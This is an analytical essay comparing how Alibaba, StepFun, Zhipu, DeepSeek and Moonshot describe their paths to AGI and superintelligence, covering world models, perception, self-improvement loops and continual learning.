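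Wu's main example was the head of a car company planning next year's model. The company usually decides which features to add or keep after rounds of user surveys and internal brainstorming. AI isn't much help because it also has only the survey results. If it had all the underlying data from the vehicle, Wu said, it could design a far better car than human teams could through discussion.

Wu is right that raw data can contain knowledge that surveys miss. Suppose drivers tell surveyors they want a bigger touchscreen, but the cars' records show that they brake late while using the screen to change the temperature. The drivers didn't mention this in the survey because they hadn't noticed it. A team with only the survey would enlarge the screen, while an AI with the records might suggest replacing the temperature menu with a knob.

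The records can't show that the knob would help, because drivers may adjust the temperature mostly in heavy traffic, where they brake late anyway. None of the cars in the records has a knob, so the company would have to run an experiment, building some cars with knobs and comparing them with the others. It would also have to decide how much extra safety was worth if the knob cost more or put buyers off. The survey may be a better source than vehicle data on what drivers would have preferred, since the data mainly shows what they did.

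Wu also compared the third stage to the change in autonomous driving from rules to end-to-end learning. Engineers used to write rules for cars to follow, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. In an end-to-end system, one network turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking, and it learns which features of the scene matter. The comparison supports part of his argument, because engineers can't write a rule for every situation on the road, and a network can pick up regularities they never thought of.

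But developers commonly train such a network on recordings of human drivers and reward it for doing what the drivers did, so the standard is still human even though the input is raw. A network trained only this way will drive roughly as people do, including some of their bad habits. For it to drive better than people, developers need another standard, such as the number of collisions in a simulator, and must let the network try things the human drivers didn't.

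AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, is a better example for Wu than the car. It learned from laboratory measurements of protein structures rather than from people's opinions, and it can predict shapes that no biologist could work out by looking at the sequence. But biologists had spent decades doing the experiments that produced those measurements. People also chose the problem, and the developers could score each prediction against a measured structure.

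Progress in mathematics and coding may also have been fast because both offer many tasks whose answers a computer can check. Go helps distinguish this explanation from Wu's, because AlphaZero became better than any human player through self-play, without studying human games. Content creation supports Wu's explanation, since models improved quickly at it although no computer can reliably check whether a story is good. Both explanations probably hold, but the clearest cases of AI surpassing people, such as Go, have been in tasks where results can be scored.

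Other researchers share Wu's starting point. Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, spoke in Shanghai about two weeks before Wu's speech. According to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), Sutton said that AI was beginning to reach the limits of human data and that continual learning would be central to an "era of experience".

DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* extends the argument with what it calls the abstraction barrier. As AI寒武纪 explains it, today's models are good at recombining concepts people have already defined, but have no mechanism for discovering new ones from nothing. A modern model trained on the scientific knowledge available before Newton would have great difficulty arriving at general relativity, even with just as much data. If the barrier is real, an ASI would have to extract new concepts from raw data, as Wu says, and then test them in physical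 experiments. The speed of those experiments could limit how fast its intelligence grew. That conflicts with Wu's prediction that technological progress would accelerate beyond imagination once AI reached this stage, at least in fields such as medicine, where a trial may take years regardless of how intelligent its designer is.

Wu said that AI must keep interacting with the real world, and his second requirement includes reinforcement learning and real-time feedback. Raw sensor data can reveal patterns that people have missed, and some of those patterns will yield useful predictions without further work. But AI has to intervene and observe the results to learn what causes what, and it needs a standard of success to improve. Wu provided for interaction and feedback but not for this standard. He specified that humans define the goals in the second stage, but he didn't say who would define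 them in the third.

### What the speech leaves out

Wu gave no date for AGI, ASI or the start of the third stage. His dated forecasts concerned money and infrastructure, including a tenfold rise in the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's data centres between 2022 and 2032. He also gave no test for moving from one stage to the next. The second stage includes both agents that handle standardized tasks and agents that work like whole engineering teams, so Alibaba could make years of progress, or very little, without leaving it. Zhipu's thresholds of August 2026 do specify the ability a model needs to move up.

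The speech has no discussion of risk either. Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own, and answered that he was optimistic. He predicted that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs (the chips that run most AI) working for them around the clock. The omission of risk is serious because he was proposing a model that adjusts its parameters after every interaction. Developers test a model before they release it, and the results hold only as long as the model stays the same. Wu's model would soon be different from the one that passed the tests. Tang Jie's plan for Zhipu, though vague, at least requires safety constraints to grow along with self-training.

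The three stages got much more attention in China than in Alibaba's own English publicity. 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, reported them as Wu's first systematic account of the path to ASI and described a self-improving ASI as Alibaba's ultimate goal. Alibaba's English account of the conference (Alibaba, 2025), published five days after the speech, mentions neither the stages nor ASI. Its "global AI roadmap" consists of investment, new data centres and new models. The closest it comes to the third stage is a hope that models will have persistent memory and continuously evolve, and a partnership with Nvidia on AI for robots, vehicles and industrial machinery. According to Geopolitechs, the Nvidia software covers synthetic data, simulation and robot training, so some of the data would come from simulations of the physical world.

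### The Wuzhen version

Wu presented the stages again on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, using new names for two of the three. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) provides a transcript for TMTPost.

| Relation to humans | Yunqi, September 2025 | Wuzhen, November 2025 | Position given at Wuzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from humans | Emergence of intelligence | Emergence of intelligence | has defined the recent wave of innovation |
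| Assisting humans | Autonomous action | Transition towards AGI | "at its very beginning" |
| Surpassing humans | Self-iteration | Realization of ASI | "far in the future" |

The stages themselves didn't change. The second still consisted of agents that use tools, and the third still depended on raw data and on models that improve themselves. Wu's view of where the industry stood didn't change much either, since he had already said in September that it was in the second stage and that its agents were immature.

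The new names did settle where AGI belongs. In September, Wu gave AGI no stage of its own, although he called better coding a necessary step towards it and discussed coding under the second stage. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025) summarized his September speech as a path from today's agents to AGI and then to ASI. At Wuzhen, he renamed the whole period of agents the transition to AGI, which suggests that AGI comes at its end. The new name is easy to misread. TMTPost's introduction to the transcript reported Wu as saying that AGI was already a reality, but he said only that the transition towards it had begun.

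"Far in the future" was also more cautious than anything Wu said about ASI in September, when he described the path as becoming clearer. The only date in the Wuzhen speech that resembles a deadline is 2035, the year by which the Chinese government wants the country to have fully entered a new stage of "smart" economic and social development. Wu was confident that China could meet this target, but it concerns the use of AI across society and doesn't require AGI.

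### The 2026 conference

At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu forecast that machines would eventually do 99.9% of all thinking, about 1,000 times as much as people. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported his estimate that they then did less than 3%, so the ratio of machine to human thinking would have to grow more than 30,000 times. Such a comparison needs a unit that applies to both human and machine thought, and the report doesn't give one. The forecast also differs from the third stage of 2025 because it is about the quantity of thinking, and a million mediocre assistants could do far more thinking than all the world's physicists without discovering any physics.

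Coverage of the speech centred on three pillars (AI models, AI chips and AI cloud computing) instead of the three stages, though some of the old terms remained. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) reported that Wu saw continuing breakthroughs in long-horizon tasks, autonomous action and self-iteration, and that he again described the path to ASI as becoming clear. He now spoke of self-iteration, the name of his third stage, as already under way, ten months after he had put ASI far in the future.

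In *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, 李 (2026) described recursive self-improvement as Alibaba's concrete path to superintelligence. The Chinese technology outlet 锌产业 reported details from a talk by Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen language models. Qwen3.8-Max used user feedback and internal test logs to find its own weaknesses, then built a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. The new data was used to train the Max model only after trials on a small model. The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds. 浙江日报's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) added that Alibaba was using the technique to train the next generation of Qwen.

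This loop clearly covers the data pipeline, one of the three jobs Wu listed in 2025. In a separate project, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs another Qwen model to an unfamiliar chip and nearly doubled the output, but that software is infrastructure for running a model, not for training one.

The loop learned from logs and comments about a software product, not from the raw physical data that Wu had made the first requirement of his third stage. Alibaba has therefore started self-learning before it has the data that was supposed to take AI beyond human knowledge, and its early results can't show whether Wu was right about that data.

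Alibaba also planned much larger models. Qwen4, which has a new architecture, was in training by the time of the conference. Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 were intended to have between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for Qwen3-Max, the company's flagship a year earlier. Wu said that the larger models should complete longer and more complex tasks and bring Alibaba closer to ASI.

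In 2025 Wu wanted AI to perceive the physical world so that it could find what people had missed. In 2026 he said that a clever brain was not enough and that AI also had to understand sounds, images, facial expressions and movements. According to 澎湃新闻, the aim now was to make AI easier for people to interact with, and 李 added that perception should also bring AI into line with human culture, taste and values.

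## StepFun: world modelling, and whether AGI needs perception

Jiang Daxin, StepFun's founder, has given perception a much bigger role in AGI than Alibaba's chief executive, who by September 2026 wanted AI to see and hear mainly so that people could interact with it more easily. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Jiang called multimodal models "the only way to AGI", according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* (2024). He also thought AGI needed at least a trillion parameters. At the conference, StepFun released a language model of that size, Step-2, along with a multimodal model and an image generator.

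Jiang predicted that models would eventually have hundreds of trillions of parameters (Chen, 2024, *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says start-up founder*). But he didn't think size alone was enough. His reason, according to Tech Edition's *The founder says Chinese AI can thrive with bigger models*, was that a model that processes images and other kinds of data can form an internal representation of the world.

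### Three stages

Jiang described StepFun's path two months later, on a panel called "The Road to AGI" at Alibaba's Apsara conference. Alibaba Cloud's programme, *Main Forum* (2024), lists the panel straight after Eddie Wu's keynote, so it almost certainly took place on 19 September, the conference's opening day according to KrASIA's *Will AI help Alibaba Cloud find its second wind?* (2024).

The wording comes from a translated transcript, not a StepFun document. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* gives the stages as "simulating the world, exploring the world, and summarizing the world". The reported Chinese terms are 模拟世界, 探索世界 and 归纳世界. 归纳 is the ordinary word for induction, or deriving a general rule from particular cases, so "inducing the world's laws" is closer to the sense than "summarizing". Jiang said that StepFun had always believed in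 this path, so he may have used the terms earlier.

A ball rolling down a ramp shows what a model would learn at each stage.

In the simulating stage, the model learns from recordings in the form of text, pictures, sound and video. After enough videos of rolling balls, it can continue a new one plausibly. Jiang's example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. It combined abilities such as interpreting images, generating them and processing speech, which OpenAI had previously handled with separate models. Jiang thought this mattered because the physical world is multimodal.

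In the exploring stage, the model acts, for example by raising the ramp or swapping the ball for a heavier one, and learns from what happens next. Its data therefore consists of observations, actions and results. Jiang's example was version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, an end-to-end system of the kind Wu later used as a comparison. Jiang thought it showed how other devices might come to explore their surroundings.

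In the inducing stage, the model looks for a rule behind the results, for example that the distance the ball has rolled grows with the square of the time, whatever the ball's weight. The data at this stage includes the model's own reasoning, which reinforcement learning rewards when it leads to a correct answer. Jiang's example was OpenAI's o1, released the week before. He said GPT-4 could break a problem into steps but kept to a single line of thought, whereas o1 could try several, notice its mistakes and go back.

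The examples fall short of the stages they are meant to illustrate. GPT-4o can describe a ramp and draw one, but that doesn't show that it can predict what raising the ramp would do. Tesla's software acts, but it can't safely run experiments on a public road. o1 was good at problems whose rules people already knew, which doesn't show that it could discover such rules from measurements.

The order is doubtful too. Jiang said that all three stages had seen breakthroughs within a few months, and the first public version of o1 accepted only text. Progress in reasoning did not have to come after progress in exploration. OpenAI may have built o1 on a multimodal model, though, so its text-only release doesn't prove that perception contributed nothing. The stages make more sense as three abilities that Jiang thinks AGI must have than as steps in a fixed order.

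### What a world model has to predict

StepFun aims to build a world model, a term developers use for several different things. An Bo, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, distinguishes world models from language models in 环球时报's *世界模型，人工智能的下一个前沿？* (2026). A language model predicts the next word from the words so far, while a world model predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action.

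A world model must predict the effects of actions. A model that only continues videos can learn that balls roll downwards, but a world model must also predict where a particular ball would go if somebody raised the ramp by ten centimetres, even if no video shows that.

In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, divides world models by what they produce. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce the underlying state of a scene, and planners produce actions. A renderer's images can look convincing even if it doesn't model three-dimensional structure. TMTPost's Chinese summary of the essay gives the example of a generated drone shot over a city that looks flawless from above, but whose buildings fall apart when the camera moves through the streets.

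By this classification, text-to-video models such as Step-Video-T2V, which StepFun open-sourced in February 2025, are renderers. Such a model may be a useful step towards a simulator, because it can't draw a moving ball well without picking up some regularities of motion. But viewers judge a renderer by how its output looks, and a scene can look right even when the ball's speed is wrong.

Zhu Jun, who was on the 2024 panel with Jiang, has since proposed a separate ladder for world models. His team identifies their core abilities as understanding, imagination and action, and divides their development into five levels. According to 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026), the team judged that existing systems had touched the first three levels but the fourth and fifth still needed breakthroughs.

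The team's own model, Motus2, lets a robot predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them. Its training data included about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people and more than 100 hours of robot movements. First-person video is plentiful and shows what people do with their hands and what happens as a result, but it doesn't contain the motor commands that a robot arm needs. Those have to come from robots, and robot data is slow and expensive to collect. Jiang's exploring stage therefore depends on robot data that the simulating stage doesn't supply.

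### One model that understands and generates

In May 2025 Jiang said StepFun would start with separate models for language, vision and sound, then build one model that both understands and generates, and finally develop that into a world model. *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that he considered the second step crucial (StepAI is another English name for StepFun). He was confident that models combining visual, spatial and other kinds of intelligence would ultimately lead to AGI.

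He said the reason for combining visual understanding and generation was to make what the model generates meaningful and relevant to its context. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a kitchen and ask for a picture of it after the sink has overflowed. If one model interprets the photograph and another draws the new picture, the first has to pass information to the second, usually as a written description. A description such as "water on the floor" leaves out which way the floor slopes and what is standing in the way. A single model could use all the information it had extracted from the photograph.

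Learning to generate video alongside understanding it might also improve a model's understanding. A model can correctly caption a video "the sink overflows" without being able to predict where the water will go. If it has to generate the next second of the video, its prediction can be checked against the recording, without human labels. Language models already learn both to read and to write this way, by predicting the next word, but visual AI has mostly kept understanding and generation separate.

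The best evidence that one model can do both comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), not StepFun. Its model Emu3 converts text, images and video into tokens and learns only by predicting the next token. Most image generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Emu3 performed about as well as leading specialized systems at both interpreting and generating images.

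BAAI then adapted Emu3 to also produce robot actions and tested it on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out several written instructions in a row. Huang said it did as well as models designed for robots.

These results show that developers can combine understanding and generation in one model without losing much. Jiang's route also requires the two skills to help each other. If they do, a joint model should beat specialized ones, but Emu3 only matched them, as one would also expect if the skills simply shared a network. Matching specialized models with one general method is still an achievement, and BAAI finished the work in 2024, so later versions may do better. Huang says that Emu3's successor, Emu3.5, began to predict physical motion and cause and effect as BAAI increased its size, data and computing power.

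Huang has a different argument for looking beyond text. He thinks developers are running out of language data but not data about the world, which could include measurements of molecules or of how hard concrete becomes when it sets. His argument is close to Wu's case for raw data. The data he describes also goes well beyond what StepFun means by perception, since no phone camera can record how molecules interact.

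### Jiang's forecasts for agents

While the world model remained a research goal, StepFun sold perception technology to device makers. At its first developer event, in February 2025, Jiang said that before agents could take off, they needed multimodality to perceive and understand the world, and slow thinking to plan, try things and correct mistakes. 环球网's *阶跃星辰姜大昕：智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元* (2025) describes a demonstration of each ability. One agent talked with its user and gave reminders suited to the user's surroundings. Another read financial news, found the stocks and sectors it affected and wrote a report.

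The contrast is useful, because the financial agent needed no eyes. Perception mattered to the agent whose job depended on where its user was.

Jiang also gave five levels for agents in cars, phones and other devices, which 郜 and 孙 (2025) list as simple tasks, combined tasks, complex tasks, tasks the agent starts by itself, and emotional companionship. These levels describe a progression of products, not a path to AGI. The top level doesn't obviously require the ones below it. StepFun was already offering Maopaoya, a companion app with various characters, in July 2024, before it had presented any agent for complex tasks. Jiang presumably meant something more demanding, such as a companion that notices from a person's voice that something is wrong and offers help unasked.

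By May he was emphasizing glasses and phones as ways to collect data about a user's surroundings. If an agent can see that the fridge is empty, its owner doesn't need to type a shopping list. Devices could therefore bring StepFun both customers and training data, although people may object to an assistant that records inside their homes.

On 12 September 2025, less than two weeks before Wu's speech on superintelligence, Jiang made three forecasts at the Inclusion conference on the Bund in Shanghai. According to TMTPost's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025), he expected agents to work for longer without human help, to move from the digital world into the physical one, and to learn from their own experience instead of people's. In GMT8Press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025), he argued that human data is limited and biased, so a model that relies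 on it alone can't surpass human intelligence.

The forecast about working time has held up best. Within a year, Zhipu described the frontier as engineering tasks lasting hours. Progress on the other two depends more on the task because, as Zhu pointed out on the 2024 panel, what to reward is much less clear in driving or creative work than in programming.

An agent's own experience can be biased as well. If a cleaning robot breaks two glasses and learns to avoid glasses, it will collect no more evidence about how to carry them. Its developers have to make it explore, which in somebody's home means accepting some breakages.

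### What StepFun had built by late 2026

StepFun completed the first part of its roadmap early. By May 2025 it had developed and released 22 foundation models, covering language, speech, images and video. It released its first reasoning model that January. The Shanghai science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) counts two StepFun models among the year's advances: the foundation model Step-3, and Step-R1-V-Mini, which reasons about both images and text.

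Judging by these releases, StepFun had only partly completed the middle step, joining understanding and generation. Image editing comes closest. To remove a parked car from a photograph, a model has to identify the car and then generate a plausible street behind it. StepFun was preparing a more advanced editing model in May 2025, but editing a still picture requires far less than predicting how a scene will change.

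None of these releases is a world model in An's sense. The news tracker traeai reported in June 2026 that another StepFun model, Step 3.7 Flash, used only 11 billion parameters at a time, generated up to 400 tokens a second and could run 40 agents in parallel. These qualities suit a model for long digital tasks, and are much more relevant to the first of Jiang's three forecasts than to simulating the physical world.

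### Zhipu's turn to text

Zhipu's management, by contrast, said in September 2026 that the company was concentrating on text because its research on multimodal models and video had done little to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Yet four months earlier its founder, Tang Jie, had reportedly called perception a precondition for long tasks.

AI前线 wrote that Tang regarded perceiving the environment as the basis for completing long tasks, but this is the outlet's paraphrase, and perception isn't among the requirements Tang listed in his long post that May. He did say, when someone asked him on X, that Zhipu would release a native multimodal model within months. "Native" means that developers train the model on several kinds of data together instead of attaching a vision component to a finished language model. In January he had also linked long tasks to sensory integration, the combining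 of sight, sound and touch.

Even on the strongest version of Tang's view, the two statements can both be true, because Tang was talking about what an agent needs in order to work and the management about what makes a model more intelligent. Suppose an agent has to book a stand at a trade fair whose organizers have published the floor plan only as a picture. If the agent can't see, it will fail however well it reasons. Being able to read the plan would let it finish the job but wouldn't make it any better at algebra.

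Tang had grouped sensory integration with memory and self-awareness, which makes it sound like part of intelligence rather than an accessory, but the September statement ranks it lower. A company with limited computing power can consider vision useful and still decide that another month of training on code would be worth more.

Zhipu's experience is also some evidence. By May 2026 the company was among the leading developers of open models, focused particularly on coding and long agent tasks, and it still had no native multimodal flagship, so native multimodality evidently isn't necessary for that level of coding. But the management's conclusion is about Zhipu's own research, and the company published no experiment to support it. A different training method, or far more video, might have given a different result. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio and video,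 according to AI前线. That is a serious commitment to perception, but its scale doesn't show that it has improved reasoning.

### Does sight improve reasoning?

Emu3 is often cited in this argument, but its published comparisons don't test whether sight improves reasoning. BAAI compared a unified model with specialized ones on seeing, drawing and moving a robot arm. To test the effect on reasoning, researchers would have to compare the unified model with an otherwise identical text-only model on problems that contain no pictures. Even without such a result, Huang said that AGI, in the sense of performing a wide variety of tasks as people do, already exists, though he left open whether AI could have self-awareness.

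In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model with no special adaptation for robots, appeared on the leaderboard of RoboDojo-Sim, which tests how well AI can handle objects with a simulated robot. This surprising result suggested that general ability can carry over to physical tasks. *对话西湖大学于开丞* (2026), 雷锋网's interview with Yu Kaicheng of Westlake University, opens with this result. Yu has worked on world models since 2023.

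If a general model can compete there, a dedicated world model may be less necessary than StepFun supposes. Developers could get much of the robot's competence by improving the general model. But the result isn't evidence against the need for perception, because a model still needs some information about where the objects are. The result may even support Jiang's case if training on images contributed to the OpenAI model's score, though a leaderboard doesn't show whether it did.

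According to the headline, Yu replied that the physical world can't wait, however strong general language models become. He presumably meant reaction time. Researchers can pause a simulator while a large model thinks for ten seconds, but a real jar falling off a shelf would hit the floor in that time. A smaller model that predicts a few moments ahead may be the only one that catches it, even if it is less intelligent.

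Robots at a BAAI conference in June 2026 showed what such short predictions can do. 环球时报 reported that one took a bin bag from a hook, opened it and fitted it into a bin. The bag is hard to handle because it changes shape at every touch. A technician said robots using the older method, which goes from images and instructions to actions, could also do this but sometimes had to grab several times. A world model predicts how several grips would turn out before the robot moves. Changing a duvet cover was still too hard for the robots. The article explains how a world model might help but gives no success rates to show how much it does.

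### Why world models fail over time

An and other researchers told the newspaper that world models were not yet stable on long, open-ended tasks. Short predictions look realistic, but in longer ones errors accumulate until the picture blurs, objects vanish or things move in physically impossible ways.

The cause is that the model makes a long prediction one moment at a time, basing each step on the last as if the last one were correct. If it mistakenly places a cup two centimetres too close to the edge of a table, the next prediction starts with the cup in the wrong place, and a few steps later the model may predict that the cup falls.

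Long simulations require very low error rates. In a simplified case, a model has a 99% chance of getting through each simulated second without a serious error, and the errors are independent. Its chance of avoiding serious errors is then about 55% over one minute (0.99^60) and 0.2% over ten minutes (0.99^600). To get through ten minutes 90% of the time, it could make only about one serious error in every 5,700 seconds. The problem is harder for real models because one error makes others more likely.

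Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move through. According to *DeepMind 世界模型再升级* (2025), it ran at 24 frames a second and kept a scene consistent for a few minutes. Three minutes is 4,320 frames, which was impressive in 2025 but is still too short to cover a household task such as cleaning a kitchen.

Such a model can be useful well before it can simulate an hour. In February 2026 the self-driving company Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce rare situations for training, such as an elephant on the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Most dangerous moments on a road last only seconds. A robot with cameras can also look again after each movement and replace its prediction with what it sees, so its errors don't have to accumulate. Accumulating errors matter most when the model has to plan far ahead without checking, or when developers want an agent to learn a long job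 entirely in simulation.

This helps to explain why text-based agents have got so far without world models. An agent repairing software can run its code and restore the old version if the repair fails, but an agent that drops a piano down a staircase can't undo the damage. The case for a world model is therefore strongest where trying things out is slow, expensive or irreversible, and weakest in the coding work that Zhipu put near the bottom of its ladder.

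### An experiment that could decide it

Part of the dispute is about definitions, which no experiment can settle. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, for example, counts perception as a faculty of cognition, so a model that handles only text would have an obvious gap. By that definition, AGI needs perception even if sight adds nothing to reasoning.

Researchers can test Jiang's stronger claim, that learning to perceive and simulate the world is necessary for general intelligence. They could begin by training three models of the same size from scratch on the same text. The first would get only that text, the second would also get a large collection of video, and the third would also get detailed written descriptions of the same video. All three would use the same amount of computing power, so the first would go over its text more often. The researchers would then give the models unpublished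 problems in mathematics, programming, physics and everyday planning, entirely in words, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

The written descriptions are included because video contains facts as well as sights. If the model with descriptions did as well as the one with video, extra information would explain the gain, and developers could supply that information as text. If the video model beat both others, and its lead grew as the models got larger, Zhipu would be wrong about the ceiling of intelligence. If all three scored about the same at every size, perception would seem to be needed only for particular jobs, as it was for the agent booking the trade-fair stand.

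A clear win for video would show that StepFun had chosen the faster route, but not that AGI is impossible without video, since a text-only model might reach the same level later at greater cost. Testing whether that route has to end in a world model would take real robots in unfamiliar homes. Researchers could compare a robot that plans with a world model against one run by a general model, with the same cameras and the same time to react, on jobs lasting from ten seconds to an hour. If Jiang's route is right, the world model's advantage should grow as the jobs get longer, though the snowballing errors suggest that it might shrink for now.

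## Companies that pursue AGI without a published ladder

DeepSeek has decided against StepFun's route. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told potential investors in May 2026 that the company worked only on the main line towards AGI, which didn't include video generation. According to Elsewhere, a Chinese publication that collected 52 of his remarks, he also thought world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. Image handling mattered to customers, but he regarded it as a component.

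DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all made AGI their goal without publishing a ladder. The main argument for not publishing one is that nobody knows in what order the necessary discoveries will come. Zhipu's experience supports this argument. Its first ladder, in December 2024, had no level for coding, but its second, 20 months later, put coding at level two of five.

### DeepSeek: restraint and continual learning

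Liang's remarks became public through a leak, which DeepSeek did not officially confirm, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported that they had obtained a record of the meeting and that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for it. The substance is therefore fairly reliable, though some of the phrasing may not be exact.

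Liang's main strategic idea was restraint, which meant passing up profits and markets to improve the odds of reaching AGI. DeepSeek put little effort into its consumer app in 2025, and at one point hardly wanted to look after its existing users. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come. The company sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, although he believed it could charge twice as much without losing many sales. He also said that discussing product lines at any point in the previous three years would have wasted time, because nobody could foresee the future.

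Liang did forecast the course of research, describing AI's development as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 was agents. Continual learning, a model's lasting improvement from new experience, would come next. He expected that a model that could keep learning could do everything people can, including developing its own successor, and he called this point a singularity. AI would enter the physical world only after that, in robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

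Liang presented this order as DeepSeek's conjecture, but it is still a roadmap because it gives a sequence and DeepSeek's current position in it. DeepSeek had shown it only to investors.

The plan depends mostly on continual learning. Liang said a model without it would not deserve to be called next-generation. According to Elsewhere, he reasoned that people keep learning on the job, whereas someone has to give an AI all the context for the same work. He considered supplying all that context almost impossible, and concluded that AI can't replace employees. He thought AI already had enough taste and intuition.

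The point about employees is persuasive. An experienced buyer at a furniture factory knows which suppliers exaggerate and which foreman to call when a delivery is late, and she has probably never written any of it down. But a model that could keep learning wouldn't necessarily be able to do everything people can do. Many people play at a chess club every week for 40 years without becoming masters, and a model could likewise remember everything that happened to it but learn too little from it.

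An investor asked DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng when the breakthrough would come, and he gave no date. According to Momentum Asia's English version, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he answered that learning "may not be a single technology – it is a problem", which might need many technologies to solve. Tang Jie of Zhipu argued in the same month that weekly model updates would effectively be continual learning, which would make Liang's next step largely a matter of engineering. DeepSeek was less cautious when recruiting in June, telling applicants that humanity was on the eve of AGI, 字母榜 reported.

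Liang put robots last because he thought general intelligence would make them possible. He said ordinary people need labour more than they need computers. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, by contrast, thought AI needed raw data from the physical world before it could surpass people. If Wu is right, a company that waits to build robots until its models can help design them, as Liang's view allows, will run out of things for those models to learn.

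How fast DeepSeek can progress also depends on chips. Liang estimated that the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions in China's largest. Even 50 billion yuan, the size of DeepSeek's first funding round, would not be enough for it to train such a model. He said that Chinese companies had never had enough computing power to find out where the benefits of scaling end. This is one reason DeepSeek is interested in efficiency, since a design that needs less computing power lets it train a larger model on the same chips.

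DeepSeek builds its models first for its own staff, according to Elsewhere, because Liang considers this the fastest way to AGI. That helps explain why he prioritizes coding agents over agents for finance or medicine. Better coding agents can speed up work on the next model, which better financial agents probably can't do.

### Moonshot: AGI as a direction

In an interview about the Kimi K2 model, apparently from 2025, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that AGI might be a direction and that nobody would reach it overnight by climbing one particular step. He pointed out that models already beat 99% of people in some mathematics and programming contests, and that these successes came one field at a time. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarizes the interview.

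He also distinguished reasoning from the ability to act. A pure reasoning model improves its answer by thinking for longer, which Yang compared to a brain in a tank, whereas an agent is connected to the outside world. His example was Anthropic's Claude, which he rated very highly as an agent although he considered its reasoning unremarkable at the time.

A mediocre reasoner that asks three carriers for quotes will probably find a better price for sending a wardrobe from Lyon to Lisbon than a brilliant reasoner without tools, who can only work out what kind of carrier ought to be cheapest.

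Yang's distinction undermines the order of OpenAI's levels, which put human-level reasoners before agents. A developer could build useful agents first and improve their reasoning later. But Claude still needs reasoning to detect that the lowest quote leaves out delivery to the door, so the example supports working on both levels at once more than it supports skipping one.

Moonshot has a list of things to scale instead of levels. According to ChinaTalk, Yang named two of them, token efficiency and long context, at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. 智东西's *杨植麟最新演讲：2027年AI将主导研究* (2026) reported that he had added clusters of agents by June.

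Token efficiency is how much a model learns from each token of training data. It matters because the supply of high-quality text is growing too slowly. Moonshot raised it by changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. For years most developers had used Adam, which treats each parameter independently. Moonshot used Muon, which accounts for how parameters depend on one another. Yang said that a model could learn as much from 30 trillion tokens with Muon as from 60 trillion with Adam.

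Long context matters because an agent must keep track of what it has already done. Moonshot's K2 could make two to three hundred tool calls in a row. For its next generation of models, the company designed Kimi Linear, an architecture that ran six to ten times faster than the standard method and did better on long-horizon tasks.

Moonshot was still scaling in July 2026, when it released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (张, 2026) reports the company's claim that K3 improved scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over the previous generation. Outsiders can dispute figures like these more easily than a claim to have reached a loosely defined level. But the figures measure how efficiently Moonshot is improving its models, not how far away AGI is.

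Yang doesn't think efficiency captures everything either. He said that future models would need more "taste", because intelligence isn't interchangeable in the way electricity is. A token from one model can't simply replace a token from another. For example, two models could each write a wedding speech with no factual mistakes, but the couple might like only one of the speeches.

This is a problem for ladders and efficiency figures, because both rank models on a single scale. It is also a problem for training, because taste isn't a verifiable task. Liang's belief that AI already has enough taste is more convenient, because it leaves continual learning as the main thing missing. But he may have meant something narrower by taste, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment to try next.

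Yang's closest equivalent to a ladder is a division of model training into three stages, which he presented at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026. In the third stage, which began that year, AI increasingly leads the research, according to 新浪网's *月之暗面创始人杨植麟：AI研究进入AI主导阶段，大模型训练将迎来新阶段* (2026). According to a second report on the site, developers relied on naturally occurring data and human labels in the first stage, in 2023 and 2024, and on verifiable tasks selected by people in the second, in 2025. The stages describe how developers train a model, so two companies in the same stage could produce models of very different ability.

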